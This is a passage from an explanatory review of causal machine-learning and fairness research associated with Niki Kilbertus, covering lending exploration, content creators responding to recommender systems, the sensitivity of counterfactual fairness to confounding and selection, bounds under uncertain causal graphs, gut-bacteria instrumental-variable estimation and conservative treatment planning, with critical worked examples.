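| Weighted exploration | Does the same, but favours those more likely to repay |
| Uncertainty-aware exploration | Lends to a random few whose 95% confidence interval includes the threshold |
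| Counterfactual utility | Makes no separate exploratory loans, but includes an estimated value for refused applicants in its training objective |

The simulation covers ten quarters, although the appendix's parameter list gives eight rounds. In the first quarter the bank sees everyone's outcomes, and afterwards only those of its borrowers. Because the data are synthetic, the researchers had the outcomes the bank doesn't see and could add bias in known amounts, for example by distorting one group's recorded repayments.

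When outcomes were distorted in this way, the counterfactual method produced much smaller gaps between the groups than the other four and reduced profit little or not at all, even though its objective contains no fairness penalty. Across the wider range of biases covered in the appendix, however, it was consistently the least profitable method, and it ranked worst on fairness when the distortion affected recorded income instead of repayment. The results for weighted exploration are more modest but probably more dependable. It earned the most in nearly every condition and generally left smaller gaps in loan rates than the naive method.

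It is also unclear what the counterfactual method optimises. Write g for the gain on a repaid loan, l for the loss on a default and p for the probability of repayment. Under the paper's definition of utility, refusing someone who would repay loses l and refusing someone who would default gains g, so a refusal is worth (1 − p)g − pl on average. The training objective printed in the preprint instead uses pg − (1 − p)l, which is the value of *granting* the loan. With g = l = 1 and p = 0.9, a refusal is worth −0.8 by the first formula and +0.8 by the second.

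If the predictions are accurate, the second formula makes refusing an applicant as valuable as lending to them, so the bank has no reason to prefer good applicants. The formula may be a misprint, but someone would have to check the code to see which formula produced the results. The group labels are also inconsistent. The main text describes A = 1 as the advantaged group, but the appendix's equations lower that group's income and repayment scores.

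### When people adapt to the algorithm

Both lending papers assume that applicants stay the same when the policy changes. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption for people who make videos, music or articles for online platforms. Kilbertus, by then in Munich, wrote it with colleagues at Cambridge, Berkeley and Cornell. It is about recommender systems rather than fairness between groups, although its experiments also measure gender bias.

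Many recommender systems represent each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers, and predict that a user will like an item if the two vectors point in similar directions. In the paper's *exposure game*, each creator chooses the direction of an item's vector and tries to capture as much attention as possible. Creator i's share of the attention of a user with vector v is

exp(v·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(v·sⱼ/τ)

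where sᵢ is the creator's item, v·sᵢ is the predicted liking, and the sum runs over all creators. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how widely the platform spreads attention. Near zero, each user sees only the best match. A high τ spreads attention more evenly, as when a platform explores by showing people items that it doesn't expect them to like most. All item vectors have length 1, so creators can't win by making their numbers bigger.

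A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no creator can gain by changing only their own content. Suppose two-thirds of users want comedy, with vector (1, 0), and one-third want documentaries, with vector (0, 1). Two creators offer the same mixture, weighted two to one towards comedy, and each gets half the attention. If one switches to pure comedy, that creator's share falls to 48 per cent when τ = 1 but rises to 59 per cent when τ = 0.05, so the shared mixture is not an equilibrium at the lower temperature. Hron and colleagues prove that no other pair of single items can be an equilibrium in two-creator games of this type, so the creators might keep changing their content indefinitely.

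An equilibrium always exists if creators may divide their effort among several kinds of item. If τ is high enough, there is also an approximate equilibrium in which all creators make the same content for the average user and none can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. More exploration by the platform can therefore make content more uniform, while less exploration encourages creators to find and defend a niche. Exploration helped in the lending papers partly because applicants did not react to it. Here creators do react, and niche content benefits them little if the platform often shows it to people it doesn't suit.

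This pull towards the average may be weak in practice. As τ rises, exposure depends less on content, so creators gain little by moving towards the average or away from it. If changing their content takes any effort or money, they may not bother.

Hron and colleagues propose using the game to audit an algorithm before a platform adopts it. A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users, reveal little about creators, because platforms can't easily separate creators into groups and creators take time to adapt. To demonstrate the audit, they trained recommenders on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and music data from 13,698 LastFM users. They then let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their items step by step until the changes became negligible. At τ = 1, the creators converged on the same content in both data sets.

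Gender bias depended on the size of the model. On MovieLens, where 71 per cent of users were men, creators had more reason to target men when recommenders used 50 numbers per vector than when they used three, presumably because larger models allow finer targeting. On LastFM, the larger models encouraged content more typical of male artists.

The simulated creators are equally skilled, know everything about the users and can produce any content they like. Hron and colleagues had no access to platform data to check whether real creators behave similarly, and they warn against treating the model's predictions as definitive. Someone could also use the same method to game a real recommender.

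They take the recommender as fixed, so the incentives it creates are a side effect. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) instead presents an economic model in which an advertising-funded platform chooses how to distribute attention among creators of differing ability. The platform's best algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the exposure encourages creators to produce more.

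## What can be concluded when the causal graph is uncertain?

Causal definitions of fairness, like most causal research in science, depend on a correct causal graph. People who are unsure of the graph can test how much a conclusion changes when the graph is slightly wrong, or report the range of answers that the plausible graphs allow. Kilbertus has worked on both approaches, the first as a doctoral student and the second in Munich.

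### A fair predictor under the wrong model

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, took the first approach. Their subject was counterfactual fairness. Formally, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a and for any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a)

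The subscript A←a′ means setting the person's group to a′ and recomputing everything that A affects. A predictor meets this condition if it uses only quantities that A doesn't affect, such as the noise terms in the structural equations.

In the main example, the aim is to predict American law students' first-year average grades from their earlier grade-point average (G) and their law school admission test score (L), without being unfair with respect to race (A). Model A, the researchers' best guess at the causal graph, has arrows from race to G and L and from G to L, and its noise terms are independent.

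1. Fit one equation that predicts G from race and another that predicts L from race and G.
2. Subtract these predictions from the student's actual G and L. The remainders estimate the noise terms.
3. Predict the first-year grade from the remainders alone.

Model B has the same arrows but allows the two noise terms to correlate, as they would if something unrecorded, such as the quality of a student's school, affected both G and L. The data don't reveal the size of this correlation, so the researchers chose a limit, p_max, and worked out the greatest unfairness possible within it. With only two features, the worst case occurs at p_max itself. They refitted the equations with that correlation, computed the G and L each student would have had as a member of another group, and fed these values to the predictor built under Model A. The average squared change in the prediction is the *counterfactual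 unfairness*:

CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ′)²

This is zero if Model A is right. A user can also find the smallest correlation that causes unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether a correlation that large is plausible.

For the law students, unfairness rose noticeably as the correlation moved away from zero, only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then faster again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. At every level of correlation, the fair predictor was fairer than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. A second test, on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, gave similar results.

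The comparison with ordinary predictors is weaker than it looks, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the two kinds of predictor differently. They scored an ordinary predictor by the average squared gap between its predictions and the fair predictor's, which doesn't measure how much a prediction would change if the student's race were different.

The test is also fairly mild. Suppose that, under Model A, moving to another group raises G by 2 points, and raises L by 1 point directly and by 0.5 for each extra point of G. The total effect on L is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If a hidden confounder explains part of the link between G and L, the true effect of G might be only 0.2 per point. To fit the same data, the direct effect must be 1.6, and the total is still 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 2. The student's counterfactual scores and the prediction therefore stay the same. In a linear model like this one, correlated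 noise terms cause no unfairness, so the unfairness in the experiments may come largely from imperfect fitting. The researchers suspect a small misspecification behind the first rise and numerical instability behind the last.

Confounding would do more harm if it linked the noise terms to race itself, which Model B rules out.

### Who gets into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that fairness data usually contain such a link. If the noise terms are independent and nothing in the model causes A, then the features people would have had in a given group don't depend on the group they actually belong to. Statisticians call this *ignorability*. A randomised trial guarantees it, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

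In the law-school data, ignorability with respect to sex would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, their grades and test scores would on average have matched those of the women who applied. In the 1950s, many of those men would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female. Even if birth sex is close to random in the whole population, selection can undermine ignorability because the people who apply to law school aren't a random sample of that population.

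Selection can make the resulting predictions unfair. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone whose grades are good enough to apply despite the disability is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding candidate without it. A model fitted to applicants instead treats this person like an average applicant without the disability.

The Adult data set, which fairness researchers often use, allows a sharper test. It contains people from the American census who worked some hours and earned more than 100 dollars a year. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in it. Ignorability among the selected people would require each woman's chance of inclusion to be 0.475 times what it would have been had she been a man, and therefore at most 0.475. But a woman in the census who meets the conditions is certain to be included, so no model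 with independent noise can give the right counterfactuals for this data set. Passing the test would not show that a model was right.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor which is counterfactually fair under a model of this kind satisfies demographic parity on the data. They argue that this is all it achieves in many applications, and demographic parity requires no causal graph. A better model would let the noise depend on the protected attribute, but data on the selected people alone aren't enough to determine how. They leave race out of their formal analysis because family wealth and neighbourhood differ by race from birth, so even the whole population doesn't resemble a randomised trial. The 2019 law-school test concerned race, so its conclusions are even less well supported.

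### Many graphs at once

The 2019 paper keeps every arrow in place. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, written in Kilbertus's Munich group, let the arrows vary too. The user lists the arrows that certainly exist and those that certainly don't. The method then looks for the smallest and largest causal effect among all graphs that fit this knowledge:

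min / max over α of Q̂(A_α, D), where the graph A_α has no loops

Here α is a list of zeros and ones that records which uncertain arrows are present, D is the data, and Q̂ is the estimated effect.

The paper illustrates this with four unnamed variables. If we label them tutoring, skill, motivation and exam grades, the question is how much tutoring improves grades. Tutoring certainly affects skill, and skill and motivation certainly affect grades. Tutoring has no direct effect on motivation or grades. Motivation may or may not affect who gets tutoring. Motivation may also directly affect skill, skill may directly affect motivation, or there may be no direct effect between them. This leaves six combinations, one of which is impossible because it forms a loop from motivation to tutoring to skill and back to motivation.

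The five remaining graphs require only two different calculations. If motivated students seek out tutoring, motivation is a confounder and the analyst should control for it. If skill increases motivation, then motivation is part of how tutoring works, and controlling for it would hide some of the benefit. Suppose tutored students score 6 points higher overall but only 4 points higher than equally motivated students without tutoring. The analyst can then conclude only that tutoring adds between 4 and 6 points.

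Checking every graph soon becomes impossible, since ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ loop-free graphs. Padh and colleagues instead give each uncertain arrow an adjustable score and repeat four steps:

1. Use the scores to draw a graph.
2. Work out which variables to control for in that graph.
3. Estimate the effect with a single regression.
4. Adjust the scores in the direction that makes the effect smaller, or larger when looking for the upper bound, with a penalty for loops.

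In simulations with randomly chosen uncertain arrows, the bounds contained the true effect at least 97 per cent of the time, but they were on average more than twice as wide as necessary.

The researchers also tried the method without expert knowledge, on data from 747 children in a study of home visits for babies with low birth weight. The test scores were simulated so that the true effect was known. They ran a standard algorithm for discovering causal graphs on ten reorderings of the variables. They treated an arrow as certain if it appeared every time, as impossible if it never appeared, and as undecided otherwise. The resulting bounds on the effect were 2.4 and 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. Each bound had a standard deviation of about 2 across repeated samples, so even the conclusion that the visits helped was not very secure.

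The search can miss the most extreme graph, so the bounds may be wrong. The method also assumes that the data include every confounder, which Padh and colleagues acknowledge is almost never true in practice. They don't apply the method to fairness. In principle it could bound proxy discrimination, which the 2017 paper defines through an intervention, but the problem of selection would remain.

### What gut bacteria cause

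An instrumental variable can help researchers estimate a treatment's effect despite hidden confounders. It must affect the outcome only through the treatment and share no unmeasured cause with the outcome. Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus (2025) use one in *Instrumental variable estimation for compositional treatments* to study how gut bacteria affect body weight. Diet and environment can influence both, and nobody can record all such factors.

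Gut bacteria pose a second problem, because sequencing measures only their proportions. If a gut contains 20 cells of one species and 80 of another, the first makes up 20 per cent. Doubling the first species or halving the second would raise that share to 33 per cent, so both changes produce the same data.

Researchers often avoid this difficulty by reducing the proportions to a single diversity score. Two common ones are

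Shannon diversity = −Σ xⱼ log xⱼ

Simpson diversity = −Σ xⱼ²

where xⱼ is the share of species j. The trouble with asking what diversity causes is that there are many ways to change it. A gut with shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent is exactly as diverse as one in which the first and last species have swapped places, yet there is no reason to expect the same effect on health. "Increase diversity" therefore doesn't describe a definite intervention.

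The scores can also disagree about which gut is more diverse. A gut with shares of 50, 50 and 0 per cent has a Shannon diversity of 0.69 and a Simpson diversity of −0.50. For a second gut with shares of 70, 15 and 15 per cent, the values are 0.82 and −0.54. The second gut is therefore more diverse by the Shannon score, but less diverse by the Simpson score. In *A Causal View on Compositional Data*, an earlier version of the work, Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus (2021) found in real data that the estimated effect of diversity on the weight of mice had opposite signs for the two scores.

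Ailer and colleagues therefore use the whole composition. They convert the proportions into logarithms of ratios, predict these from the instrument, and then regress the outcome on the predicted values. A penalty favours explanations that involve few species. In their hardest simulation, with 250 species and ten instruments, the method's average squared error in predicting an intervention's effect was 99, compared with 3,366 for a regression that ignored confounding. But the method needs strong instruments. When the researchers weakened them in a simpler simulation, the error in the estimated coefficients rose from 1.1 to 26.

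The real data came from 57 newborn mice, 35 of which had been randomly assigned a very low dose of antibiotics, which served as the instrument. Random assignment rules out confounders between the antibiotic and weight. The dose was too small to detect in the blood, so the drug plausibly affected weight only through the gut. The method selected the ratio of *Blautia* to *Anaerostipes*, two types of bacteria, as most influential for weight gain. A regression that ignored confounding selected a different pair, which included *Lactobacillus*. Another group's analysis of the same mice also pointed to *Lactobacillus*.

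One yes-or-no instrument can't separate the effects of many bacteria. Suppose the antibiotic raises one log-ratio by 0.5, raises another by 0.25 and adds 1 gram of weight. The two effects, b₁ and b₂, must satisfy

0.5b₁ + 0.25b₂ = 1

Effects of 2 and 0 fit this equation, as do 0 and 4 or 1 and 2. The penalty selects the first pair because its coefficients have the smallest total. It thus selects whichever ratio the antibiotic changed most, and the mice's weights determine only the size and sign of the effect. This may be why the method chose the same bacteria when the researchers changed how it measured errors in predicting weight. Ailer and colleagues make no firm biological claims and say that only further experiments can settle which bacteria matter. In the 2021 version, they also warn that the antibiotic is a weak instrument.

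### Planning treatment with an imperfect model

Even if the causal structure is right, a model fitted to limited data will make mistakes, and these matter more when somebody uses the model to choose a treatment. Suppose 100 treatment plans all have a true score of 10, where lower is better, and the model's predictions are typically off by 2 in either direction. The plan with the lowest predicted score will appear to score about 5, because searching for the best plan tends to select the one the model is most wrong about.

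Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026), in *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, propose a remedy called SigCTO. Their paper is due to appear at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2026. They describe a patient's state X, such as tumour size and drug concentration, by

dX = μ(X, U)dt + σ(X, U)dW

The first term is the expected change under treatment U and the second is random variation. A neural network learns both from past records, which may contain measurements at irregular times. SigCTO then looks for the plan u that minimises

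predicted cost(u) + λR(u)

where R(u) measures how far the predicted course of the illness under u is from the true one. With λ = 2, a plan with a predicted cost of 4 and a mismatch of 3 scores 10. A plan with a predicted cost of 6 and a mismatch of 0.5 scores 7, so SigCTO prefers it.

Schneider and colleagues prove that the true cost can't exceed this score if λ is large enough. Nobody knows how large λ must be in practice, because that depends on the true costs. Nobody can observe the true response to an untried plan either. The researchers estimate R from patients held out of the training data, by comparing whole trajectories, including the order in which changes occur.

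They tested SigCTO on simulators of lung cancer and Covid-19, where they could calculate the true result of any plan. On two cancer tasks with λ = 100, the true cost of its plans averaged 7 and 19 per cent of the cost of plans chosen without the penalty. With an existing kind of penalty that the researchers adapted from reinforcement learning, the figures were 39 and 66 per cent. SigCTO also beat two methods for predicting treatment effects, but those were limited to a list of 100 plans. When SigCTO's model was limited to the same list and used without the penalty, it did about as well as those methods, so the advantage came from the wider search and the penalty, not from better predictions alone.

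The evidence from real patients is weaker. In 10,826 intensive-care records of patients with septic shock, larger penalties were associated with larger prediction errors, but the correlation was only 0.26. The researchers couldn't test new plans on these patients. In further simulations, the penalty sometimes made plans worse when the model couldn't see part of the patient's state or when hidden factors strongly influenced which treatment patients received. Both conditions are likely in hospitals, where doctors often respond to signs that the records omit.

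SigCTO also tends to stay close to past practice, because that is where it has data. It may therefore miss a better treatment that doctors have rarely tried, much as the strict bank in the lending papers never discovered its good borrowers.

### What an experiment cannot reveal

SigCTO was partly funded by DYNAMICAUS, Kilbertus's European project. According to CORDIS, the EU's project database, DYNAMICAUS aims to define causal effects in models that combine scientific equations with machine learning, and to measure how uncertain these models' predictions are under untried interventions. Its intended uses are climate policy, healthcare and pandemic preparedness. In *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments*, Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider (2026) show why this uncertainty can remain even with perfect measurements. They study systems of the form ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state,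 ẋ its rate of change, u the experimenter's input, and A and B are unknown matrices. For example, if ẋ₁ = −x₁ + θx₂ + u and ẋ₂ = ψx₂, and x₂ starts at zero, it stays there whatever u is, so the experiment reveals nothing about θ or ψ. Two systems that differ only in θ look identical unless x₂ starts at a nonzero value. They call the part of the system that an experiment can reach its *visible subspace*. They prove that a single experiment with a sufficiently varied input completely determines the behaviour inside this subspace, but leaves n(n − k) numbers in A undetermined, where n is the number of quantities and k is the dimension of the visible subspace. Repeating the experiment from the same starting point with other inputs doesn't reduce that number.
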